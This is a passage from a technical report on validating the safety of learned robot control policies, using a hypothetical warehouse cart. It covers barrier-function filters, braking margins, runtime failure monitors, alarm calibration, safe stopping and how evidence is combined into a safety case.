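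How much energy is acceptable depends on what the machine hits and how. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) limited a robot arm to 0.265 joules where it might hit a hand that was free to move, 0.014 joules where it might clamp the hand, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. The 19-fold difference between a free and a clamped hand is relevant to a cart that could pin someone against a shelf, but the values themselves don't apply to a padded bumper hitting a shin. The company would have to consult official limits for that.

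A workspace limit keeps a cart away from places such as the edge of a loading dock, but if the cart's position estimate drifts by 30 centimetres, so does the boundary. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks coordinate frames and camera calibration on the robot, as well as limits on actions and workspace. The robot does not execute an action that violates those limits. The policies are programs written by an AI coding agent rather than imitation policies. Ten of 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and eight of those ten succeeded on real arms. These counts measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the checks contributed to safety.

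### Rules on task order

A rule that bars loads taller than 1.2 metres from the ramp would prevent the accident with the top-heavy pallet. A small program can record the load at pickup and enforce the rule, even if the policy has no memory of the pickup. The program should apply the rule when the cart chooses its route, because a cart stopped at the top of the ramp blocks the way.

Several rules can apply at once. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) includes a task in which a robot must stack coloured blocks in a given order. One version uses a separate filter for each block. When several filters reject the same action, the robot takes the alternative from the filter with the lowest safety value, which indicates the most danger. That alternative may not satisfy the other filters. On the cart, a rule to keep a fire door clear and a rule to stay a metre away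 from people could together leave no permitted movement, so the designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

Rules can block a policy's wrong steps without adding the steps it lacks. For example, a rule against pouring water near a power strip would keep the strip dry, but the robot would still need a policy that can move the strip.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* restricts the machine's actions gradually as it approaches a limit. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then permits only actions a for which

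ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action a, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the machine is far from the limit, but not at all when it is at the limit. A machine that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition therefore stays safe. If the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action, the one that minimises ½‖a − a_policy‖².

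Suppose the cart drives straight towards a shelf and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. The action a is its speed, and d is its distance from the shelf. Then h = d − 0.5 and ḣ = −a. If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the condition becomes a ≤ d − 0.5. The table shows what happens if the policy proposes 2 metres per second at every distance.

| Distance from the shelf | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the filter |
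|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s (unchanged) |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The cart still stays half a metre from the shelf even though the policy never commands it to slow down. But the calculation assumes the cart can change speed instantly.

### The cart's stopping distance

A cart with real brakes needs a barrier function that includes its stopping distance:

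h = d − (vτ + v²/2b)

where d is now the distance to the obstacle itself, v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the braking deceleration. Suppose that the simulator assumes no delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second, the simulated cart stops in 0.5 metres. If the real brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the real cart travels 0.4 metres before it starts to slow and another metre while braking, or 1.4 metres in all.

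A filter tuned in the simulator therefore lets the cart approach an obstacle at full speed until it is 50 centimetres away. The real cart covers 40 of those centimetres before the brakes act, and hits the obstacle at about 1.9 metres per second. With the correct values, the filter would have limited the cart to 1.1 metres per second at that distance. More simulated tests would not have revealed the error, because the simulated cart's brakes match the values used in the filter.

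Curcio and colleagues observed a failure of this kind on a real drone. They compared their two learned controllers with one they had mathematically proved safe for a simplified model of the drone. All three performed about equally well in the manufacturer's detailed simulator. On the real drone, the proven controller was slower and failed when a powerful fan blew on the drone, while the learned controllers completed the course. Curcio and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the simplified model and the real drone.

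Their learned controllers had no such proof, only statistical evidence from simulated runs. The controller that flew most smoothly had been trained with random errors of about 5% in its observations and 1% in its actions. The experiment therefore suggests that allowing for errors in the model, by whatever method, is better than relying on a proof that assumes there are none.

### Moving people and safety margins

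People can walk towards the cart while it brakes. *Reachability analysis* accounts for this by calculating every position a machine or person could reach within a given time. Römer and colleagues apply it to a robot arm up to 1,000 times a second. Their filter takes the next piece of the arm's planned motion and adds a complete stop at the end. It checks whether a person could get in the way before the arm has stopped, allowing for measurement error, sensor delay and the person's maximum speed. If the check passes, the arm carries out the planned motion. Otherwise it performs the last stop that passed. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, as long as the assumed limits are correct.

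To get the same protection for the cart, its engineers would use the worst values they consider possible. Suppose these are a braking deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.3 seconds, a position error of 10 centimetres and a person hurrying towards the cart at 2 metres per second. The table gives the clear distance the cart needs.

| Cart's speed | Simulator's brakes, still obstacle | Real brakes, still obstacle | Worst case, approaching person |
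|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.4 m | 5.3 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.45 m | 2.7 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.16 m | 1.6 m |

These margins would remove the error in the simulator-tuned filter, but they would also slow the cart considerably. If its sensors cover only 1.6 metres past a blind corner, it has to take the corner at 0.5 metres per second, even when nobody is there. Overtaking would be harder still, because even at almost zero speed the cart needs 0.7 metres of clearance in case the person steps sideways during the delay. In a narrow aisle, it would have to wait behind anyone on foot.

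Römer and colleagues therefore use two kinds of constraint. When a robot and a person only share a space, the robot must stop before contact is possible. When they work together, contact is acceptable below an energy limit. The company could apply the second kind to overtaking by choosing a speed and a bumper that make a collision harmless. It would then rely less on predicting what people do, but it would need evidence about the injuries that collisions cause.

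Checking a whole range of actions adds another margin. In the filter by Geiger and Straehle, if a tested action leaves a worst-case clearance w, and the clearance changes by at most γ per unit of action, then every action within w/γ of it is also safe. Their general formula for γ is c · max(1, βᵀ), where c measures how quickly the clearance changes with the state, β is the most that one step can magnify a difference, and T is the number of steps ahead. With c = 1, β = 1.1 and T = 30, γ is about 17. If a tested speed leaves 30 centimetres of clearance, the result then covers only speeds within 1.7 centimetres per second of it, so the filter would need many tests or reject many safe actions.

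In Geiger and Straehle's experiments on recorded highway driving, the constrained policy imitated nearly as well as unconstrained ones. This is encouraging evidence that constraints need not make imitation much worse, but the experiments did not use a real vehicle.

### A verified navigation policy on a real robot

Reachability analysis can also test the policy itself before deployment. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, not imitation, to train a small network to drive a wheeled robot past obstacles to a goal. The training penalty emphasised the worst runs instead of the average.

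After training, they calculated the range of actions the network could produce if its inputs were slightly wrong. For each state the robot had visited, they took nine actions from this range and checked whether any would cause a collision before the next decision. The *safety rate* is the share of states where none would. They then ran the policy 500 times on a real robot, in a laboratory laid out to match the simulation.

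| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all states | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, states in runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

He and colleagues conclude from the steady safety rate that the policy kept its verified margins on hardware, but collisions became nearly five times as common, occurring in 40 of 500 runs (8%). The safety rate barely reflects these collisions because it averages over all states in all runs, and a run can pass the check in 91% of its states and still end in a crash. At a safety rate of 99.2%, an errand of 280 decisions would contain about two states that fail the check.

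The check also covers only one decision at a time and assumes the robot moves exactly as commanded. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the difficulties of real operation, including sensor noise and motor delays. They describe the check as a sampled test of robustness, "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". The check took about 2.5 seconds per state, during which the cart could travel five metres, so it could not act as a filter while the cart drove. It also required an unusually small network, and policies that work from camera images are normally much larger.

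The study therefore shows that a formal-looking measure can stay the same while collisions increase, even in a matched laboratory, but not that constraints hold on a real machine. A company that uses such a measure should report collisions next to it.

### Filters that push a policy off its recordings

The evidence for filters that intervene during a run is stronger. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed a barrier-function filter on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which controlled a real robot arm. In each run, an obstacle blocked the direct path to a sponge's basket or an open drawer. Every run without the filter included a collision, but none of the 240 filtered runs in the main test did. If those runs are independent, the collision rate under these conditions is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

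However, the filter often prevented the policy from finishing the task. The table gives success rates, each from 20 runs. All policies were trained on the same number of demonstrations. "Ordinary" demonstrations follow the direct path, "varied" ones take curved or offset paths with no obstacle, and "avoidance" ones go around an obstacle in several ways.

| Model and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
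|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues explain that the filter had moved the arm off the demonstrated paths. Training on varied demonstrations largely solved this, even though they contained no obstacles, but it did not replace the filter. With the filter off, the π0.5 policies trained on varied or avoidance demonstrations avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of the sponge runs, and in 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

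Römer and colleagues instead use a filter that only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has chosen, so the arm stays in familiar positions. The policy does not receive the arm's speed as an input, so slowing the arm does not produce unfamiliar inputs. In a sorting task with a person's hand moving through the workspace, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and 43% with a barrier function. Across four tests, the average success rate was 80% with the filter and 79% without it. The unfiltered policies broke the safety limits 56% of the time, but these limits count a movement as unsafe if contact would be possible before the arm could stop, even if the arm touches no one.

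Braking works well when the obstacle will move away, as a person usually does. It cannot get the cart past an abandoned pallet, which requires either a policy that has learned detours or a person to move the pallet. The company could use braking for people and train the policy on varied routes for fixed obstacles.

If the filter covers every way the cart can do harm, an unvalidated policy may fail its errands but will not injure anyone. If the filter covers only collisions, a policy in an unfamiliar situation may steer back and forth until its load shifts, or stop in front of a fire door. A filter can therefore reduce one risk and increase another that no constraint covers.

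### People the sensors miss

A filter can keep the cart away from a person only if it has the person's position. In Huang and colleagues' system, an image-recognition program finds the obstacle, a depth camera measures it, and the filter keeps an ellipsoid around the obstacle separate from one around the robot's gripper. If the program fails to recognise the obstacle, the filter has no ellipsoid to avoid and allows the movement.

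Simulated comparisons can hide this problem. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter to work from a robot's own camera as the robot drives among simulated people. The two existing filters it compares against receive each person's exact position from the simulator. A real cart never has this information, so such filters' results are closer to an upper limit on what they could do in a warehouse.

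Engineers usually add a margin for measurement error, as Römer and colleagues do. This covers a person who is 10 centimetres from where the sensor places them, but not one the sensor misses altogether. If the cart's camera missed one person in 1,000 while overtaking, it would miss someone about every three days. It is better to rely on simpler sensing for the most important constraint. A laser scanner that stops the cart for anything within range doesn't have to recognise a person, although it would also stop the cart for a harmless sheet of plastic. The filter can also treat any space the sensors cannot see as occupied.

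### Hazards nobody has written down

A barrier function for a shelf is a one-line formula, but many hazards are harder to define. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains a filter to recognize what leads a robot to spill an open bag, without an explicit formula for the bag's contents. On a real arm running an imitation policy, the filter occasionally pushed the policy into unfamiliar situations from one of the starting positions, which lowered the success rate. A learned filter can therefore have the same side effect as a hand-written one.

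*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) goes further, calling constraints written as explicit formulas "an unrealistic requirement in novel environments and tasks". Its mobile robot learns household tasks, such as loading an oven, from a video of one person doing each task. Before acting, the robot samples movements similar to the person's. A set of networks then estimates how likely each movement is to cause each kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The robot chooses the movement whose most likely failure has the lowest probability. If none looks safe, it backs up and tries another way.

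The safety networks learned to predict failures in simulation, where failures do no damage. On seven real tasks, the robot learned more safely and efficiently than the comparison methods, including versions without the safety networks. Bahety and colleagues also found that predicting failures required a less exact simulator than transferring a whole policy. This seems plausible, since a network can detect that an arm is about to hit a door even if the simulated door's weight was inexact.

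But learned constraints lack the main advantage of fixed ones. Their predictions can be wrong in situations unlike the training data, so they need validation themselves, and they cover only the kinds of failure included in training. The cart would sensibly have a hard speed limit and a verified stop for people, with learned filters for lesser hazards such as shifting loads. A runtime monitor might catch some of the remaining hazards if its alarm comes early enough.

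### Testing the filter with a hostile policy

The company can begin testing with no one in the aisle. Engineers would brake the cart from several speeds, with different loads, floors and levels of wear, and compare each stopping distance with the filter's worst case. A single longer stopping distance would disprove the filter's model. If 300 stops all stay within the limit, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops under those conditions would exceed it.

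If the policy doesn't matter, the cart should be as safe with the worst possible policy as with a good one. To test this, engineers could train a second policy in simulation to hit a foam dummy as often as possible, then run both policies behind the same filter in a closed aisle for 300 crossings each. No contact in either set would suggest a contact rate below 1% per crossing for each policy and provide some evidence that the filter works independently of the policy. If the second policy hit the dummy 12 times and the ordinary one never did, the cart's safety would depend partly on the policy, and the company would have to validate the policy as well.

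Some of the crossings should use a dummy in dark clothes or one half hidden behind a pallet, because contacts in those runs would show whether the weak point is the sensors rather than the brakes.

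## Whether a monitor can detect failure in time for a safe stop

With the brakes assumed so far, the warehouse cart travels another 1.4 metres after a stop command at top speed. A runtime monitor therefore has to raise its alarm at least 0.7 seconds before the cart would otherwise hit something.

Monitors rely on four kinds of indirect signs. The observations may look unlike those from earlier successful runs, for example because a shelf has collapsed. The policy's actions may be uncertain or change abruptly. The machine may stop making progress. Finally, a network trained on past failures may predict that the current action will lead to failure.

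### Inconsistent actions and lack of progress

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, present Sentinel, which combines two detectors. It monitors policies that plan in action chunks and choose at random among several reasonable plans. Such a policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight and then plan again, so the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. The first detector checks whether the two agree:

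1. At each planning step, it samples many possible plans instead of one.
2. It measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets of plans over the moments they share.
3. It adds this distance to a running total for the run.
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

The detector compares whole sets of plans because two single plans can differ harmlessly. The distance between the sets is small if half the cart's plans pass a pallet on the left and half on the right, both before and after replanning, but large if nearly all the plans switch from left to right.

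A policy can also fail consistently, for instance by carefully putting an object in the wrong place. The second detector therefore uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is on course to finish, based on the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. In simulated tests dominated by consistent failures, the first detector caught 44% of them, and the two together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also distinguishes erratic failures from failures of progress.

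In the one real-world test, a mobile robot had to push a chair under a table. Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69% and the false-alarm rate as high as 45%. The alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. Agia and colleagues do not report how much time that left before any damage, and they say the method detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

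### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions

An unfamiliar scene is a poor reason for an alarm by itself. Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that flag unfamiliar scenes on a simulated task in which robots close boxes of new sizes. All three flagged every run, failed or successful, because the boxes were unfamiliar, even though the policy could often handle them.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when both the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns the policy's encoding of the scene into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs, so its errors stay small in familiar scenes and grow in unfamiliar ones.

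To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of plans, divides the space around the robot into cells, and counts how many plans lead to each cell at each future moment. The *entropy* at that moment is

E = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of plans that lead to a given cell. If eight of 16 plans take the cart to one cell left of a pallet and eight to one cell right of it, E is 1. If they scatter over 16 cells, E is 4. The spread in metres could be the same in both cases, but only the second suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

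FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period. Römer, Kobras and colleagues argue that a running total for the whole run, as in Sentinel, identifies failed runs mainly because they last longer. In their comparison, running totals could increase accuracy but triggered alarms much later.

Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER detected 92% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. It also flagged 35% of successful runs. The researchers chose the length of the recent period and the type of threshold based on results from these same tasks, so FIPER might perform worse on new ones. When either score could trigger the alarm, the best version detected 93% of failures, on average 20% of the way through, but flagged 57% of successful runs.

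### A predicted safety value

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) estimates, before anything looks wrong, whether a robot arm is heading for failure. At every step, the system scores whether the camera can see the target object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines the scores into one value, h, weighting them by the stage of the task, since a hidden object is a bad sign during the approach but normal during the grasp, when the gripper blocks the view.

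A second network predicts the lowest value still to come:

Q(s, a) = min(h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, a′))

Here s′ and a′ are the next observation and action, and γ is 0.99. A negative Q predicts failure. Unlike Sentinel and FIPER, this network needs examples of failure. Ahmed and Begum collected them in a simulated copy of the scene built from 100 photographs. They did about 500 runs per task, of which about 40% failed.

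When Q turns negative, the system adjusts the action, as a filter would. On two real tabletop tasks with 50 runs per condition, this raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100%, though at least one of these figures is inexact, since 25% of 50 runs is 12.5. This result measures the monitor and the correction together. On detection alone, the monitor flagged 98–99% of failures and no successes in 270 runs, which were apparently simulated. The network that combines the scores was trained on 270 runs with the same split of successes and failures, so the test may have reused its training runs.

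| | Sentinel | FIPER | TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 simulated, 1 real | 3 simulated, 2 real | 2, each simulated and real |
| Real test runs | 20 | 40, of which 20 are Sentinel's | 200, half of them without the monitor |
| Failures detected | 10 of 10 real ones | 92% | 98% to 99%, apparently simulated |
| Successes flagged | 1 of 10 real ones | 35% | None, apparently simulated |
| Time of the alarm | 9.6 seconds after the start | 30% of the longest permitted run | 410 or 23 milliseconds before failure |

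Only TAIL-Safe reports a lead time, but it gives two values, 410 milliseconds in the main text and 23 milliseconds in the appendix. The 23-millisecond lead time is shorter than the 100 milliseconds between updates of the system's camera-based scores.

### Setting the threshold from past runs

Sentinel and FIPER set their thresholds by *conformal calibration*, which in its simplest form has three steps:

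1. The policy completes M successful runs in the conditions where it will work.
2. The engineers note the monitor's highest score in each run and sort the M scores from lowest to highest.
3. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate δ and take the score at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the runs' highest scores. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. It therefore exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, whatever the scores measure.

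The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. Sentinel and FIPER used ten runs for each real task, which can guarantee a rate no lower than 1 in 11, or 9%. Guaranteeing 5% takes 19 runs, and guaranteeing 0.1% takes 999. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the rate for any one set can be higher. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance of getting a threshold that flags more than 10% of successes.

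Calibrating on successful runs does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. That would require recordings of failures. The calibration runs must also be safe, because simulated agents often touch obstacles in runs that finish successfully. If a company calibrated its monitor on every completed delivery, the monitor could treat brushing past people as normal.

The guarantee no longer holds if the company sets the threshold in simulation and uses it on the real cart, because the runs come from different conditions. Suppose the highest score in each successful simulated errand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The 5% threshold is then about 13.3. If noise in the real camera adds 3 to every score, the monitor flags 44% of successful errands, which the company would notice on the first day. If real scores are instead 3 points lower, false alarms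 almost disappear and the monitor would seem to work unusually well, but it would miss a failure that scores 12 on the real cart and would have scored 15 in simulation.

FIPER's tests show the effect of changed conditions. The two types of threshold that the guarantee covers flagged 13% and 16% of successes, although δ was set between 1% and 10%. Most of those successes came from runs with altered objects or starting positions, outside the conditions of the calibration runs. The guarantee does not cover the more sensitive threshold that produced the 92% detection rate.

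Recalibrating on the real cart takes about a day, the time needed for 999 successful errands, which is much less than proving the cart safe would take. The company would have to recalibrate again after changing the policy or the camera, and probably when the temporary staff arrive in December.

### One real failure in 54 alarms

Suppose that one errand in 1,000 fails, and that the monitor detects 95% of failures and flags 5% of successes. In 100 days, the cart completes 100,000 errands:

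| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Errand would fail | 95 | 5 |
| Errand would succeed | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 54. In Sentinel's chair test, where half of the runs failed, ten of 11 alarms were correct. On the cart, where failures are much rarer, only about one alarm in 101 would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

The operators would deal with about 51 alarms a day. At two minutes each, they would spend an hour and 42 minutes checking alarms to find one failure. Somebody who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time, so checks may well become careless. If the monitor detected 95% of failures but operators wrongly dismissed half of the real alarms, together they would catch only 47.5% of failures. Operators might also ask for a higher alarm threshold, which would make the monitor miss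 more failures.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 without any loss of detection. Adding a second check and requiring both to raise an alarm could help. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about one in four alarms would be right, and the pair would still detect 90% of failures. FIPER combines two scores in this way, but their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, a collapsed shelf can make the scene unfamiliar and the policy uncertain, so both scores could raise a false alarm even if the cart would have got past it.

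An automatic response does not depend on the operators' patience. When the monitor raises an alarm, the cart could slow to 0.5 metres per second and stop only if the alarm persists. The 50 false alarms a day would then cause some delay but would not need anyone's attention.

### Fitting the stop into the time available

The time between the first detectable sign of danger and the harm has to cover every step of the response:

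T > t_detect + t_decide + τ + v/2b

T is how long the harm would take to happen if the cart kept moving at speed v. The last two terms are the cart's stopping distance divided by v. The delay τ (0.2 seconds) and deceleration b (2 metres per second squared) are the same as before.

The table assumes that the monitor takes ten readings a second and that a remote operator needs five seconds to look and decide. The 14-second figure is GPT-4o's average reply time in Agia and colleagues' tests.

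| Basis for stopping | Detection | Decision | Delay and braking | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reading | 0.1 s | none | 0.7 s | 1.6 m |
| Five bad readings in a row | 0.5 s | none | 0.7 s | 2.4 m |
| Five bad readings, then an operator | 0.5 s | 5 s | 0.7 s | 12.4 m |
| Progress check by GPT-4o | 14 s | none | 0.7 s | 29.4 m |

Agia and colleagues accept the slow progress check because a stalled task seldom needs urgent action. The check is fast enough for a cart stuck behind a pallet, but too slow when the policy has confidently turned a cart with a top-heavy load towards a ramp.

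TAIL-Safe's lead times come from a robot arm, and a cart's would differ, but they indicate the rough scale. If the alarm came 410 milliseconds before the collision, the cart could stop in time only from speeds below 0.84 metres per second. If it came 23 milliseconds before, the cart would hit the obstacle before the brakes acted, whatever its speed.

A cart at top speed cannot stop in time if someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, even if the alarm is instantaneous, so a cart with a monitor still needs the speed limit at blind corners.

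### When stopping is dangerous

Switching off the motors does not always bring a machine to a safe condition. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, study two-legged robots, which fall over when they lose power. An emergency stop for such a robot is a manoeuvre in itself. A separate controller has to bring it to a stable standing position, and this works from some states but not from others. They define a state's stoppability as

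V(x) = the probability that a stop beginning in state x reaches the stable position within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit

Researchers trained a network to predict from a robot's current state whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop before reaching a state where it no longer could do so safely. To get training examples, they recorded a real robot carrying an object, copied its states into a simulator and triggered a stop from each. About 30% of the stops failed. Typically, the feet stayed in place but the upper body hit something as the robot moved to a standing position, because the stop controller had no information about the robot's surroundings.

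On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. The labels apparently came from simulated stops again, so the test does not show how often the real robot would have stopped safely. With higher floor friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tended to trip as it slowed abruptly.

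Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states would satisfy SIL 2, an industrial reliability requirement. They reached 99.4% in simulation by making the network more cautious, but it then classified 38% of safe states as unsafe. Recognition stayed below 99% in the real-world test, and accuracy in a simulator with the wrong friction would be weak evidence of meeting SIL 2.

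Stopping a car in a live lane can cause a crash. Suppose a driverless car stops just beyond a bend on a fast road, and the driver behind sees it from 80 metres away while travelling at 30 metres per second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, that driver hits it at about 20 metres per second. Sun and colleagues give pulling over to the roadside as an example of a car's safe condition. Pulling over requires steering and a view of the traffic alongside, so it may depend on the same sensors whose failure set off the alarm.

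The cart has similar problems on a smaller scale. It could block a fire exit or stop behind a reversing forklift, and hard braking can tip its load. A box 40 centimetres deep, with its centre of mass 1 metre above the deck, starts to tip at about 2 metres per second squared, the braking rate assumed here.

The company could mark the stretches where the cart must not stop, and let it enter one only if a simple backup program could drive it slowly to the end. The backup might follow markers on the floor and stop for anything its laser scanner detects. It would need its own tests, with different loads and on wet floors, because it takes over when conditions are unusual.

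### People as the fallback

The company could have a person take over instead of designing an automatic fallback for every situation. In *interactive imitation learning*, a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong, and the corrections become new training data. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* notes that existing methods usually require the person to watch constantly and step in before a mistake happens. It trains a monitor on the shared experience of robot and person to predict the outcomes of future actions and alert the person early. The person's workload falls over time, and success rates were 23% higher than with the comparison methods in simulation and 40% higher on real hardware.

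These results support using people to improve a policy and to help with difficult tasks, but they do not show that a person who has been doing something else can prevent a collision with less than a second's notice. At top speed, the cart travels 10 metres in the five seconds allowed for an operator's decision.

Even with plenty of time, the person can be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin. The person can also make the first mistake. In a demonstration by Ahmed and Begum, a remote operator pushed a robot arm towards a predicted failure, and the system locked the controls and brought the arm back.

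People are better suited to the decisions that come after the cart stops. An operator can check whether the aisle is clear, free a trapped load or send someone to move a pallet. The cart should stop without waiting for the operator to respond, and it needs an automatic alternative where stopping is dangerous.

### Confident mistakes

Monitors are most likely to miss failures in which the policy confidently and consistently does the wrong thing. One common method trains several copies of a policy from different random starting points and raises an alarm when they disagree. When Ahmed and Begum trained five copies, disagreement scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. In a familiar scene, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

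Most of the other signals would probably fail to detect the top-heavy pallet on the ramp too. If the camera can't see the load, the scene looks familiar. The policy has driven down this ramp many times, so its plans are certain and consistent. The cart also makes good progress until the load falls. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores rise, and here neither would.

A model that predicts a safety value could detect this failure only if it was trained on tall loads on ramps and its input included the load's height. The simulator that supplied the failures also limits the model's predictions. Ahmed and Begum report that their simulated copy of the scene predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. They consider its predictions unreliable when objects are more than 5 centimetres or 30 degrees from their demonstrated positions.

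When engineers discover a confident mistake, they can usually write a rule against it, such as the height limit for the ramp. The monitor is still useful for failures that make the policy hesitate or stall, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the policy is right.

### A test for one hazard

To test whether the monitor is good enough for people stepping out at blind corners, the company could begin by recording its alarms without acting on them. The installed policy drives the cart while a foam dummy moves into its path, and the cart hits the dummy whenever the policy fails to brake. For every contact, the engineers check whether an alarm came early enough for the fallback to have prevented it. An alarm 0.3 seconds before contact at top speed counts as a miss.

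The monitor has to be tested on contacts caused by the installed policy, because the actions of the hostile policy used to test a filter would not show the same signs as the installed policy's mistakes. If the installed policy fails to brake in 2% of crossings, collecting 59 contacts takes about 3,000 crossings, or 100 hours at two minutes each. If the monitor raises a timely alarm for all 59, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of such failures. Poor lighting or a half-hidden dummy would produce contacts faster, but the result would then apply only to those conditions.

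The expected number of injuries per day is

encounters per day × share the policy mishandles × share of those without a timely alarm

With one encounter a day at blind corners, the expected injury rate is 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 a day, or about one injury every 2.7 years. That would meet the illustrative tolerance of one a year. If only half of the contacts came with a timely alarm, the cart would injure someone every 100 days on average, and the monitor would not be enough to meet the tolerance.

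Overtaking is much harder because it happens 300 times a day. Even if the monitor missed only 5% of failures, the policy would have to mishandle no more than about one overtaking in 5,500, and the company would first have to show that the policy meets that limit.

The engineers would then switch the fallback on and repeat the crossings with different loads and floors, since a timely alarm does not prevent an injury if the stop fails. They would also run the cart on ordinary errands for a week and count the false alarms, because warehouse staff might want to switch off a monitor that raises too many, however well it detected failures in the tests.

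## How the evidence is combined into a safety case

The warehouse cart's brake tests, staged crossings and false-alarm counts each cover part of its behaviour. Before the cart works among people, the company has to explain how these results fit together and what none of them covers. A safety case is a written version of that explanation. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that make a safety case the central requirement for self-driving road vehicles. Robots come under separate rules, which deal much less with learned behaviour.

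### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement about the machine that could turn out to be false, such as "the cart stops before it touches anyone who steps out at a blind corner". *Evidence* is a record that bears on the claim, such as test results or a calculation. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. An *assumption* is anything the argument relies on without showing it to be true.

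The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) asks for evidence on the vehicle and how it will operate, its safety analysis, the tests, and how the organisation manages safety. It also asks for an argument, which test reports alone do not provide, that this evidence is complete enough to support the overall claim.

For the blind corner, the evidence could be 300 braking tests that all stayed within the filter's worst case and a log showing that the cart never entered the corner faster than 0.5 metres per second. The argument is that the cart then needs at most 1.6 metres of clear distance, which its sensors cover. One assumption is that nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. If someone ran towards it at 4 metres per second, the cart would need 2.9 metres, so the claim would be false even though every test result was correct.

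### What each kind of evidence can support

Kim and colleagues classify a study as formal, statistical or empirical by the strongest safety claim its analysis directly supports. The cart's 1.6-metre calculation is formal, because its result follows with certainty from its assumptions. The 300 braking tests are statistical, because they support an upper bound of about 1% on the share of longer stops. DexDICE's ten real runs past two obstacles are empirical.

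Kim and colleagues count robustness results as safety evidence only when the test conditions or measurements relate to a hazard, such as a collision or excessive force. If the cart still delivers its goods in dim light, that shows capability. The same runs become safety evidence if the engineers also record how close the cart came to people. ZALT's success rate in the maze does not meet this standard.

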